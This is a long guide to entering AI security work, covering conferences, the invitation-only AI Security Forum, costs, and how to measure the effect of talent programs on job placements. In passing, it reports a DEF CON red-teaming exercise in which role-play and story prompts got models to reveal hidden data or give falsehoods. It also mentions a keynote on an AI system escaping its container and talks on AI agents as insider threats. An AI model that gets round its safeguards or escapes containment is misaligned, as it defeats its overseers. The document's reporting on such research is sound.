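The most direct way into AI security is to meet someone who is hiring, which is easiest at a small meeting. The AI Security Forum planned its August 2025 meeting in Las Vegas for about 200 people and listed 26 speakers, or roughly one person in eight. Many of the speakers ran a security team, a research group or a startup. According to S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026), Black Hat drew more than 23,000 people in 2026, and DEF CON is now about as big. A head of security who speaks at either may have a queue of people waiting afterward.

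Large conferences are better for showing work in public. The AI Village, a community that runs its own program within DEF CON, introduced poster sessions in 2026, scheduling two or three posters an hour with their authors present to defend them. At Black Hat's Arsenal, researchers demonstrate open-source security tools and let visitors try them. Black Hat announced 89 in-person demonstrations for 2026. Either format lets a future employer question an engineer about something they made, as a good technical interview would.

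An event can also show an engineer which problems are still open. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk at the Paris forum in February 2025, Lahav and Nevo described priorities that experts had repeatedly suggested to them. One was to work out what each higher level of security would cost an AI company, including lost productivity. Someone who has run security budgets could start on that without access to a frontier model. The talk is online, so engineers can learn about these problems without attending a forum.

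### Public contests at DEF CON

*World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) describes DEF CON as the largest annual gathering of "ethical" hackers. Its AI Village became widely known in August 2023 for a public red-teaming exercise. About 2,200 visitors had 50 minutes at a laptop to make language models from eight companies misbehave, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number or giving false information. Some of the most successful methods looked like ordinary use, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story.

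The 2024 exercise was closer to professional security work. Participants looked for cases where OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not behave as described in its documentation. They wrote reports, and a panel that included the model's developers decided which ones deserved a cash bounty. Nearly 500 people took part. A well-argued report from this exercise would be a better work sample than a high score from 2023, because it shows the writer can persuade a developer that a flaw matters.

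In 2026, the main contest required participants to build an AI agent that attacked practice targets on its own. All the agents ran their models through a central service, so nobody could win by buying more computing power. Teams could have up to five members. The contest would suit the penetration tester with four years' experience, who could leave with working code and perhaps a result to put on a résumé.

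DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a much larger contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams spent two years building systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and the final took place at DEF CON 33 in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the $4 million first prize.

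Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge, spoke at the AI Security Forum the same week about using the results to protect critical infrastructure. This work uses AI to defend other software, so a finalist who wanted to protect model weights would have impressive engineering to show but would still need to learn how training clusters work.

### What the open conferences cover

AI is also a large part of Black Hat. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 of 121 briefings (29%) as covering AI security or AI-assisted hacking. Rousseau works for Straiker, a company that sells AI security, and may have defined these topics generously. In its announcement, Black Hat names AI as a main theme and promises over 100 briefings, but does not say what share are about AI.

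Rousseau names 29 of the briefings. Ten are about attacking AI agents or assistants, such as a retailer's shopping assistant. Nine are about using language models to find flaws, write exploits or do similar work. Six cover defenses and two cover policy. Only two are about the infrastructure that runs AI, and neither is about stealing weights. One comes fairly close to frontier AI security. It describes attackers who took over clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs across many machines, and used them to infect other clusters.

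AI talks at Las Vegas's August conferences are also shifting toward attack. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from two years of DEF CON, Black Hat and BSidesLV, a smaller conference in the same week. Talks that paired AI with terms for attack rose from 23 to 47, while those that paired it with terms for defense fell from 19 to 17. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, classified talks by the words in their listings. The rise in attack talks is large enough to take seriously, but the small fall in defense talks could be noise.

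Two newer conferences have a similar emphasis. [un]prompted met in San Francisco on March 3 and 4, 2026, for people who use or defend AI at work. The catalog *[un]prompted Conference* lists 53 talks, mostly about securing companies' AI agents or using agents to find flaws. An Intel talk on confidential computing with remote attestation was probably the closest to frontier AI security, though it was about protecting the data users send to a model. The organizers planned a second conference for around September.

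Stanford's AI security conference brings together academics and practitioners. In *The Real World AI Security conference 2026*, Stanford Security Lab promised results from every stage of AI development, including training. But in the lab's program, nine of the 28 published talk titles mention prompt injection, and none mentions theft of model weights.

Here is a rough comparison with the AI Security Forum:

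| Program | Sessions counted | About protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hat 2026, AI briefings named by Rousseau | 29 | 0 |
| AI Village 2026, posters | 34 | 1, on distillation |
| [un]prompted, March 2026 | 53 | 0 |
| Stanford, June 2026 | 28 | 0 |
| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas 2025, specialist tracks | 19 | 5 |

The counts rely on titles and short descriptions, so they could miss a talk that only briefly covers theft of weights. The Black Hat count also leaves out keynotes, including one of the conference's most relevant sessions, in which two OpenAI employees presented their investigation of an AI system's escape from its container. The incident also involved the AI company Hugging Face. According to Semgrep, a recording of the keynote came out early.

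The gap has ordinary causes. Thousands of companies run AI agents that attackers can trick, but only a few own model weights that a foreign government would steal. A researcher can attack a shopping assistant from home and present the result, but can't easily test the defenses of Anthropic's training cluster. The people who know those defenses have good reason to keep quiet. An engineer who has seen only the open programs might easily conclude that AI security is just about prompt injection.

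### The AI Security Forum in Las Vegas

The AI Security Forum began with a 2023 meeting called the X-infosec Forum, probably the DEF CON event with about 100 people that Ladish has described. Ladish, Caleb Parikh and a third organizer ran the next one on August 8, 2024. In their invitation, *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24*, they said there was a significant chance that someone would develop transformative AI within ten years, and that securing it was necessary to prevent a global catastrophe. Their goals were establishing a common understanding of the problem, "mobilising talent to fill the most pressing gaps" and encouraging people to work together.

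The 2025 forum took place on August 7 at the Palms, a casino hotel. Parikh organized it with Harrison Gietz, Nandini Shiralkar and Eli Parkes. The ARM Fund ran it jointly with ERA, which has its own AI fellowship. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, helped pay for dinner. Hack Club, an American nonprofit, is the forum's fiscal sponsor.

The day began with talks for all attendees. Sella Nevo of RAND reviewed the past year in frontier AI security. Jason Clinton then described how Anthropic had reached ASL-3, a protection level in the company's own safety policy that is separate from RAND's level 3. Joshua Saxe of Meta argued that companies would have to combine many imperfect defenses to secure AI agents, as they do against malware.

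After lunch, guests chose among 19 talks, discussions and workshops in four tracks:

- **Securing AI infrastructure** had six sessions, including one on hardware supply chains and one on using cryptographic proofs to protect weights.
- **Hardware-enabled verification** had two, both on ways to check what a computing cluster is doing.
- **AI for defensive security** had six. At least three of these were really about protecting AI companies, including two by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on AI agents as insider threats.
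- **Offensive security and evaluations** had five, mostly on building AI hackers or measuring how good they are.

Several sessions could have given an infrastructure engineer ideas for a project. Jacob Lagerros, who runs the startup Ulyssean, planned to show how someone might attack one of the world's largest AI clusters, using only public material such as satellite images, amateur drone recordings and utility diagrams. Mauricio Baker of RAND covered open problems in verifying a cluster's work, then set aside time to discuss how attendees could get involved. Wim van der Schoot, a security engineer at Anthropic, ran an exercise in which participants made decisions for AI labs and governments.

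The speakers included staff from Anthropic, Meta, Cisco, Oracle and IBM. Government speakers came from DARPA, the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British research funding agency. Nobody on the speaker list worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though their staff may have attended as guests.

The schedule also included three half-hour breaks for demonstrations and a one-hour demo fair after dinner began. The fair was probably the most useful part of the day for people who had brought something to show but didn't work for a well-known employer.

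The organizers do not seem to have announced a Las Vegas forum for August 2026. They may have held one privately or focused on Washington that year. Anyone planning for August 2027 should check whether a forum is scheduled.

### Paris, Tel Aviv and Washington

The Paris forum, on February 9, 2025, had about 200 participants and focused more on policy. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) describes a keynote on European rules by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and a talk by Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on when a company should be required to have extreme security. On the technical side, Lagerros discussed how a model on a computer with no network connection might leak data by changing how much power the machine uses.

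FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, ran the Paris meeting jointly with the ARM Fund and put the recordings on YouTube. Watching them is a good way to decide whether another forum is worth traveling to. Lahav and Nevo's talk is a good one to start with because it requires no background in AI, and it ends with a direct request for people to join the field.

The Tel Aviv forum on December 10, 2025 was the best one for meeting funders. The AI Security Forum listed Chaver of Coefficient Giving as a speaker, along with investors from Halcyon Ventures and TLV Partners. Irregular's technical chief also spoke. A security engineer who wanted to start a company could have met a grantmaker, an investor and a possible competitor there. Someone hoping to join Anthropic's security team would have done better in Las Vegas, since Anthropic had no speaker in Tel Aviv. The organizers again planned for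 about 200 people, and the forum coincided with CyberWeek, an Israeli security conference, so local engineers could attend both.

The Washington meetings are mainly for people in policy or national security. About 150 people attended in 2025, including staff from NVIDIA, the leading AI companies and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State. Speakers included members of Congress. Three workshops covered model weights, AI hardware, and cooperation between government and industry. The organizers scheduled the next meeting for June 18, 2026, at the Conrad hotel, with much the same subjects plus threat intelligence sharing.

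Their announcements differ on how many Washington forums there have been. The AI Security Forum calls the 2025 meeting the first and the 2026 one the second, but the application site for DC AI Security Forum labels the 2026 meeting "3rd Annual". The first count is more likely right because it identifies the first meeting, while the other is only a label. "3rd Annual" may be counted from 2024, when the forum took its current name and met in Las Vegas. If the June meeting went ahead as planned, there have been two in Washington, though no account of how it went seems to be public.

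### What it costs to attend

| Event | How to get in | Price of entry |
|---|---|---|
| BSidesLV | Buy a pass | $110 |
| DEF CON, including the AI Village | Buy a pass | $520–$600 |
| Black Hat, exhibition hall and Arsenal only | Buy a pass | $799 |
| The AI Summit at Black Hat | Buy a pass | $2,499 |
| Black Hat briefings | Buy a pass | $2,495–$3,399 |
| AI Security Forum | Apply, and wait for an invitation | No ticket price announced |
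| Stanford conference | Check the next announcement | Not published with the 2026 program |
| [un]prompted | For practitioners; check the next announcement | Not in the catalog |

The price of a Black Hat pass depends on when someone buys it. *Your Complete Guide to Black Hat USA 2026, Las Vegas* (Stephenson, 2026) lists the briefings pass at $2,799 in late June 2026, with an academic price of $1,999. Black Hat also offered scholarships to students and military veterans, and some vendors gave discounts to people who agreed to meet their sales staff.

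Black Hat's briefings are hard to recommend to someone paying their own way into frontier AI security. The example grant application earlier allowed $1,800 for one conference, including travel and lodging. A DEF CON pass would leave at least $1,200 of that for the trip, while the briefings pass alone would exceed the budget by $999. Black Hat also publishes slides afterward, and the recordings eventually reach YouTube. The briefings are still worth attending for an engineer whose employer will pay, especially if the employer sees them as ordinary professional training.

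The AI Summit, a one-day event attached to Black Hat, is a weaker choice even if an employer pays. Its advertised subjects are how AI changes the threats to companies and how companies can defend themselves. Black Hat promised an Anthropic executive on a panel at one of its six summits, but one panelist doesn't justify spending $2,499.

BSidesLV is the best value of the three Las Vegas conferences, and Semgrep describes it as the most practical for working professionals. It added an AI track in 2026. Its recordings come out about four months after the event, sooner than Black Hat's. About two-thirds of DEF CON's 2025 program never became available afterward, which gives people more reason to attend that conference in person.

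The forum is probably the cheapest event to enter, since the Las Vegas meeting had no advertised ticket price and included breakfast, lunch and dinner. Guests still had to travel to Las Vegas and find a room during one of the city's busiest weeks, which favors people who can take the day off and pay for the flight.

### Does selection favor people who already have connections?

Invitation-only forums probably miss some qualified people who have no contacts in the field. The organizers advertised the 2024 forum on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most security professionals would never have seen it. They asked readers to recommend other guests and said they were inviting a similar group to the previous year's.

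The AI Security Forum also draws repeatedly on a small group of people. Eight of its nine listed advisers spoke in Las Vegas in 2025. Some overlap is natural, since an organizer would want advice from the same experts they want on stage. The pattern was weaker in Tel Aviv, where only four of the 20 listed speakers had been on the Las Vegas list four months earlier. These figures cover only speakers, and newcomers are more likely to be in the audience. The organizers don't appear to have published how many people apply, get in or attend for the first time.

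The organizers have good reasons to choose their guests. Space is limited, and a forum with thousands of visitors would lose what makes it useful to a job seeker. Security staff can also speak more freely when they know who is listening, and the forum's policy on sharing information suggests that its organizers take this seriously. For Washington, they wanted people "actively engaged in securing AI systems and infrastructure", which makes sense if the purpose is to have officials and engineers solve problems together.

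It makes less sense if the purpose is to bring new people into the field. Someone already securing AI infrastructure at a large company may make useful contacts but doesn't need help entering the field. The access-control engineer whom two AI companies rejected would gain more from attending but looks weaker on an application. The 2024 invitation promised to mobilize talent and to invite much the same people as before, and it's hard to do both well.

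Open conferences exclude people too, because tickets are expensive. Black Hat costs $2,799, while the forum may admit a stranger who has a good application but no money for a ticket. The forum could keep its advantages and still be fairer by reserving perhaps 40 of its 200 places for first-time attendees, advertising them at BSides conferences and publishing how many people applied. Recording the less sensitive talks, as the Paris organizers did, also helps people who don't get in.

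A rejected applicant can still meet some of the same people at hacker conferences. In August 2026, Clinton appeared on a DEF CON stage with Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026) describes their panel, which was about releasing models that help both attackers and defenders. The AI Village also held smaller conversations, including an hour on what national security can teach people who design AI agents. A speaker from British government security led it, and visitors were free to interrupt.

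### Planning for one event

Suppose the access-control engineer from the payments company has money for one trip in 2027. The engineer has published a note on how one job on a shared cluster could read another job's files, and wants to show it to people who run large clusters.

The AI Security Forum is the best match, but admission is uncertain, so the engineer should plan a trip that is worthwhile without it. If the forum is in Las Vegas in August, the engineer could go to DEF CON the same week. In 2024 the application deadline was 19 days before the forum, so anyone who waited for a decision before booking a flight would have paid more. An engineer who lives near San Francisco could start with [un]prompted or Stanford and spend little on travel. Black Hat Europe opens in London on December 7, 2026, according to Black Hat, but that is too soon to prepare a demonstration.

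**Applying.** The Washington organizers reviewed applications as they arrived and had limited space, so it helps to apply early. A good answer is specific about what the applicant would contribute. For example:

> I manage server access at a payments company. This year I showed that one job on a rented GPU cluster could read another's files, and I have a partial fix. I would like to demonstrate both and hear from people who run larger clusters about where the fix would fail.

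If someone at the forum already knows the engineer's work, the engineer could ask them for a recommendation. The 2024 organizers invited recommendations, and refusing to use the system will not make it fairer. The engineer should also apply to show a poster at the AI Village or a tool at Arsenal, and could nominate themselves to speak at the next Stanford conference. Stanford's lightning talks are less intimidating. They are five minutes each, without slides, in an open half-hour session.

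The demonstration should take about three minutes and work without an internet connection. The engineer could start two jobs, have one read the other's file, turn on the fix and show the visitor that a second attempt fails. A recording is a sensible backup in case the software breaks. The demonstration should contain nothing from the payments company, and the engineer should run it on a spare laptop with no work accounts because many of the people in the room will be hackers.

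It also helps to prepare one real question, such as what would happen if 10,000 machines needed the fix during a training run. An expert will probably enjoy answering it more than hearing only a pitch. The engineer should install any required software before a workshop. One Las Vegas workshop in 2025 asked guests to arrive with Docker, a program for running containers, already working.

Three or four good conversations are a realistic goal for one day at an event. Stephenson advises leaving gaps in the schedule because the best conversations often happen between sessions. Stephenson also advises waiting if a presenter is busy with a demonstration. The engineer can look through the speaker list for people who run clusters or hire for that work, then go to their smaller sessions. It is reasonable to say plainly, "I'm looking for a job in this area. What would you want to see from someone with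 my background?" The answer is useful even when there is no vacancy.

The engineer should send a follow-up message within two or three days, while people still remember the demonstration. It needs only a sentence about the conversation, a link to the work and one request. If the person mentioned a vacancy, the engineer should apply that week and then ask whether they would tell the hiring manager what they saw. If an expert pointed out a flaw in the fix, the best follow-up is to correct it and send the result a few weeks later.

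## How to tell whether a program caused a placement

Suppose the access-control engineer demonstrates the fix at a forum and joins an AI company's security team six months later. The forum's organizers, the funder that paid for the trip and the people who ran a bootcamp the engineer took that spring could each list the hire as a success. Anyone adding up their reports would count one engineer three times, and the engineer might have got the job anyway by applying again. Funders and applicants need to know how much a program changed the outcome.

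### What each number proves

| What a program reports | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Attendance | People turned up |
| Satisfaction | They liked it, at least when they filled in the form |
| Published work | They can finish a project, perhaps with a lot of help from a mentor |
| Job change | They moved, possibly to a job outside frontier AI security |
| Placement | They now protect frontier AI systems for a living |
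| Additional placement | They would not be doing so without the program |

Even job changes are hard to count. Correlation One's *Cyber Advance for Women in MENA* describes a 20-week cybersecurity course in Egypt and Jordan and reports that 117 of its 133 graduates (87%) found new or better employment. An outside evaluator put the figure at 76%, based on the 96 graduates who answered surveys before and after the course. The course enrolled 160 people, so if none of the dropouts found new or better jobs, the rate among everyone who enrolled was 73%. The evaluator also found that 66% of the graduates it reached were employed in June 2026. None of these figures counts only cybersecurity jobs, and the course had no comparison group.

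### The formula

Additional placements depend on two rates:

additional placements = participants × (placement rate with the program − placement rate without it)

A program can observe its participants' placement rate by following them. It has to estimate what that rate would have been without the program, because it can't observe the same people not taking part.

Consider an imaginary course that costs $220,000 for 20 people, close to what Open Philanthropy granted for the London bootcamp. Eight participants take frontier AI security jobs within a year, and five of those eight would have done so anyway. The rates are 40% and 25%:

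20 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 3 additional placements

The course cost $27,500 per placement but about $73,300 per additional placement. The second figure rises to $110,000 if six of the eight would have moved anyway, and to $220,000 if seven would have. The cost per placement is $27,500 in every case, so it is a poor basis for choosing between programs.

Without the course, some of the five might still have moved a year later, and an earlier start is worth something when the work is urgent. A funder can compare the two rates at six months and again at 18. If the gap has closed by 18 months, the program helped people enter the field sooner but didn't increase the number who entered.

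An employer may also have had another candidate it could have hired. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a field gains a person only if the role would otherwise have gone unfilled or gone to someone worse. If one of the three additional hires displaced an equally good applicant, the course added two people to the field, at a cost of $110,000 each.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a nonprofit that helps people find work in animal charities, tries to measure its impact in a single unit, roughly the value of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an effective charity. It credited its online course with five units, based on interviews and rougher inferences. The method gives important jobs more weight, but it still relies on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

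### When people don't reply

Suppose only 12 of the 20 participants answer a follow-up survey, and eight of them have frontier AI security jobs. The organizers could advertise a 67% placement rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the eight who didn't answer has such a job, to 80%, if all of them do. If five people would have moved anyway, the course produced between three and 11 additional placements, at a cost of $20,000 to $73,300 each.

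People with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true figure is probably below 67%. The comparison group is also hard to survey, because applicants a program rejected have little reason to answer its emails.

Looking up public profiles avoids much of this. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) used LinkedIn to follow women seeking technology jobs in Poland. It had outcome data for everyone in its main comparison and for 94% of people in another. Security professionals may be harder to trace, because some avoid LinkedIn and others join agencies they can't name. A program could ask applicants at the start how to reach them later and whether it may use their data.

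### Why one cohort cannot settle it

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To meet those standards, a study comparing two placement rates, p₁ and p₂, needs roughly this many people in each group:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 40% and 25%, the required number in each group is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 150. The imaginary course would have to run eight times, at a cost of $1.76 million, to have that many participants. With the comparison group, the study would follow about 300 people, two and a half times as many as Chaver counted in the whole field.

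With 20 people in each group and the same rates, the estimated effect is still 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44. The course might have produced nine additional placements or prevented three. A finding of "no significant effect" wouldn't show that the course failed, because a study this small would miss a real 15-point effect more than four times out of five.

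Large effects are easier to detect. Distinguishing a 40% placement rate from a 10% rate takes about 30 people in each group, so two runs of a course might be enough if its effect is that large.

### Selection

The easiest way for a program to get a high placement rate is to admit people who are already employable. A program that admitted only engineers with ten years' experience securing cloud systems could teach them nothing and still report a high rate.

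In the Polish study, women who wanted technology jobs applied for four months of mentoring by senior women in the industry. Each mentor named two applicants she would be happy to take, and Athey and Palikot chose one of the two at random. A year after the program, 61% of the 151 mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 46% of the 147 in the control group, an effect of 15 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 26). Without the control group, the organizers could truthfully have reported a 61% placement rate, though about three-quarters of those placements would have happened without the mentoring.

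Athey and Palikot also followed applicants whom no mentor had picked. After 13 months, 19% of them had technology jobs, compared with 43% of the control group and 52% of the mentored women. Comparing participants with ordinary rejected applicants would have put the effect of mentoring at 33 percentage points, but 24 of those came from the mentors' choices and only 9 from the mentoring. These figures exclude women whose profiles gave no starting month for a job. Including them raises the effect of mentoring and probably reduces the part due to the mentors' choices, so the two may be closer in size.

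Choosing the strongest applicants may reduce a program's effect. Mentors with management experience picked women who had a 38% chance of finding a technology job without mentoring, and raised that chance by 26 percentage points. Other mentors picked women with a 55% chance and made almost no difference. The groups are small, and the managers may have helped more because they had better contacts. Still, funders who reward high placement rates give programs a reason to accept the applicants most likely to find jobs without help.

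Asking successful people what helped them is also misleading. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, relies partly on surveys and conversations with people already working on AI risk. These people may accurately describe what influenced them, but asking only them leaves out everyone who had the same help and never entered the field.

### Comparisons a small program can make

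Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 AI safety talent programs and found that none had published any comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, and a program that scores its applicants already has most of what it needs to do this. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which programs can usually check online. For AI security programs, the outcome would be a placement in frontier AI security.

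The comparison is fair if the people on either side of the cutoff are about equally good. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's own data, supports that assumption. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. This suggests that the order of two applicants ranked next to each other is a weak guide to which is better. However, these figures cover only admitted applicants, and a cutoff can still separate strong applicants from clearly unqualified ones.

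Near-miss comparisons are less informative about a program's effect on its best participants. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, someone who works with the training program ML4Good wrote that the top three people in a class of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A near-miss comparison is more useful for deciding whether to expand a course from 20 places to 25 than for deciding whether to run the course at all.

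A lottery gives stronger evidence, because chance alone decides which entrants get a place. It doesn't have to include every applicant. Suppose a course has 20 places, five outstanding applicants and 30 good ones whom the reviewers can't confidently rank. The organizers could admit the five, randomly select 15 of the 30, and track the job outcomes of all 30. They should explain the lottery before people apply.

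Organizers who don't want to turn anyone away can stagger the start dates. They could admit 40 people, assign 20 at random to a spring course and 20 to an autumn one, and compare the two groups just before the autumn course begins. The comparison covers only the first few months, and it may overstate the course's effect because people with a place in the autumn may put off looking for a job.

An early trial of Year Up, an American job-training program for young adults, had a similar weakness. Its 41 control group members could reapply after ten months, and about 30% of them later joined the program (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021, *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*). The measured gain in earnings fell from 64% in the second year to 12% in the fourth, and it is hard to know how much of the fall came from control group members getting the same training.

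Only employers can say much about whether they had another good candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if this person had not applied. Managers could also say how they found the person. A few AI companies and institutes employ most of the people in this field, so a funder could cover much of it with a couple of dozen short conversations. These answers can't replace a comparison group, because an employer can't know whether the person would have applied without the program.

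### What trials of job training found

The best evidence on training people for a particular industry comes from programs for low-paid workers in the United States. One of these, WorkAdvance, combined careful screening, training for one industry, help finding a job and support afterward. MDRC (2020) evaluated it with 2,564 people enrolled through four local providers between 2011 and 2013. The providers screened applicants before random assignment, so screening affected the program and control groups equally.

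According to Katz and colleagues, an offer of WorkAdvance training raised the share of people whose current or latest job was in the training's target industry by 24 points after about two years, from 21% in the control group to about 45%. The offer also raised average earnings in the second and third years by 13%, or $1,965 a year.

The results varied widely between providers. Per Scholas, which trained people in New York for IT jobs, raised the share of participants working in its industry by 42 percentage points. At St. Nick's Alliance, whose fields included pest control and environmental cleanup, the increase was 11 points, but participants earned no more than the control group because jobs in those fields paid about the same as the jobs they would otherwise have had.

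Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports ten years of results for the 700 people in the Per Scholas part of the trial. People who were offered the 15-week training earned about $42,000 (16%) more than the control group over the ten years. The yearly gains shrank toward the end and were no longer statistically significant in years nine and ten. From the fifth year on, the training had almost no effect on whether people had a job, which suggests that it mostly helped people get better jobs.

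Per Scholas cost $5,754 per person in 2013 dollars. Dividing that by 0.42 gives a rough cost of $13,700 for each additional person working in IT. Its cost per person was about half that of the imaginary AI security course, and its effect was nearly three times as large, so the effect accounts for more of the difference in cost per additional worker.

We shouldn't expect mid-career security specialists to see the same earnings gains. Most people in the Per Scholas trial were unemployed, and many were training for help desk jobs. Mid-career specialists already have good jobs, and more of them would probably move into AI security without help, so a program would make less difference.

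Per Scholas's admissions policy does apply to AI security courses. Per Scholas looked for people who could finish the training and succeed in IT but were "not so qualified that they could easily find a job" without it. An AI security course with the same policy would pass over a senior cloud engineer who can apply for jobs today in favor of someone with a specific gap.

Displacement may be a smaller worry here than in most job training. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which helping some job seekers hurt others' chances when unemployment was high, but not when workers were scarce. Experienced AI security engineers are scarce, but it is less clear that recent bootcamp graduates are.

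Athey and Palikot's participants are closer to career changers, with about seven years' work experience on average. Among those with more than five years' experience, mentoring raised the share working in technology by about 20 percentage points. A cheap online course in which people built a portfolio project helped those with less experience but had no measurable effect on this group. This suggests that introductions may help a mid-career engineer more than practice projects do. But the projects were standard exercises in app design and web programming, and an original attack on a GPU cluster may impress employers more.

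### Whether a small field can afford to find out

Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, argued against choosing fellows at random. Kidd expects transformative AI within a few years and thinks every cohort matters. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best applicants, and the program can't risk annoying them.

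This is a reasonable objection to a lottery across the whole applicant pool. It is weaker against the Polish design, in which mentors took only people they had chosen. Those mentors were volunteers too, and 151 of the 160 agreed to name two applicants and have one picked at random. As Thomas-Walters replied, a near-miss study of past cohorts doesn't change who gets in or delay anything.

Small organizations have run trials before. Animal Advocacy Careers randomly offered career calls to about half of 134 applicants and an online course to half of 321. Setting up and running the calls took about 15 weeks of staff time, and the course took about ten. Six months later, people offered either service reported more changes to their plans or behavior than the control groups did. But the control groups were less likely to answer the second survey, and when another research group reanalyzed the data,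 none of the differences was statistically significant. The trials were too small and relied too much on survey replies to show much about whether the services worked.

A 20-person course therefore shouldn't spend much on a trial of its own. Its organizers can define a placement before the course starts, keep every applicant's score and look up every applicant after six and 18 months. At ten minutes each, checking 200 people once takes about 33 hours. Coefficient Giving funds enough of these programs that it could require the same records from all of them and combine the results, which is the most realistic way to reach 150 people in each group. It has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the programs it funds track outcomes.

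## What the published record shows about placements

No program designed for experienced security professionals appears to have published how many of its participants later took jobs protecting frontier AI. Some larger programs publish job placement figures, but these cover AI safety as a whole, without a separate count for security jobs.

| Program | Participants | Followed up | Time since taking part | Who counted | Published job result |
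|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp | 20 places in London, 10–12 in Singapore | Unknown | 15 months; 7 months | Nobody publicly | None found on December 6, 2026 |
| Heron fellowship | Not published | Unknown | About 6 months | Nobody publicly | None found on December 6, 2026 |
| AI Security Forum | 150–200 at most meetings | Unknown | Up to 3 years | Nobody publicly | None found on December 6, 2026 |
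| Navigators Incubator | Not announced | Too early | First cohort | – | Too early |
| Coefficient Giving career grants | No total given with the profiles | 4 chosen recipients | Up to 6 years | The funder | Four careers, no rate |
| BlueDot transition grants | 84 grants | Grantees report to BlueDot | Varies | BlueDot | No rate given with the program's terms |
| Anthropic fellows | Over 200 | Not stated | Up to about 18 months | Anthropic | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
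| MATS, first four cohorts | About 157 | 72 (46%) | Up to about 2 years | Alumni, in a survey | 78% in alignment work |
| MATS, all cohorts | 446 | Not stated | Up to 4 years | MATS | About 80% in "AI safety/security" |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 offers | Career histories and a survey | About 2 years | BlueDot | 123 in AI safety, up from 18 |

None of these results has a comparison group, so they show at most that people moved, not that the programs caused the moves. In nearly every case, the organization reporting the move also ran or funded the program.

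### Programs for security professionals

The London run of the AI Security Bootcamp ended in August 2025, so its participants have had 15 months to change jobs. Job changes are an awkward measure of its success, though, because the organizers designed it for AI safety researchers and engineers. They may have wanted a researcher to return to the same job with better security habits, which wouldn't count as a placement.

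The Singapore run of the AI Security Bootcamp is a better test because it was aimed at experienced security professionals, and seven months is long enough for a few of them to have moved into AI security jobs. Three searches on December 6, 2026 turned up no retrospective, alumni list or job figure for either run.

A third run also seems to have been planned. The *Opportunities Board*, a list of jobs and courses on the effective altruism movement's main website, advertised a seven-day AI Security Bootcamp in Las Vegas for experienced security professionals, with a deadline of June 21, 2026. The listing named BlueDot Impact as the organizer. BlueDot asks its grantees for regular reports, so it may keep better records of what bootcamp participants do next.

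One search on the same date found no outcomes for Heron's fellowship. Fellows could keep their jobs while taking part, so few would have needed to look for a new job right away. A low placement rate after six months would therefore be weaker evidence against Heron's fellowship than against a program that people quit their jobs to join.

The AI Security Forum has published detailed schedules, its speakers' employers and the logos of past participants' organizations, but those employers and organizations are where people worked before they attended. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* likewise describes a mix of people from government agencies, AI labs, cybersecurity teams and think tanks. This is good evidence that a job seeker could meet an employer at the forum, but three searches found no attendee survey and no record of anyone being hired as a result.

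Job placements are harder to trace to a forum than to a course, because a job may come from a ten-minute conversation that nobody recorded. The organizers could still email all 200 guests a year later and ask whether they had changed jobs and whether anyone they met at the forum had helped.

### Four people who received career grants

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients of its career grants. All four now work on AI or biological risks, but none was a security professional who moved into protecting AI models.

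Alexandra Souly comes closest. She was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. The grant let her resign, study for a summer and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at a Berkeley research center, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, an early and widely used test of how well models resist jailbreaks, before joining the UK AI Security Institute, where she has spent two years on the team now called the Red Team.

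Some of Souly's work there is close to frontier AI security. She has tested models before their release and co-written a paper with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, which attackers can use to plant a backdoor. But her current job is to look for signs that models are misaligned rather than to protect them. She also started as a software engineer, so her career isn't evidence that a grant can move a security professional into the field. BlueDot and Coefficient Giving could each reasonably count her as a success.

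Bryce Cai studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a company that made biology software easier to use. His grant covered living costs and a week at Constellation. He had planned introductory projects on interpretability and AI control, but dropped them when the biosecurity organization SecureBio offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio hired him full-time.

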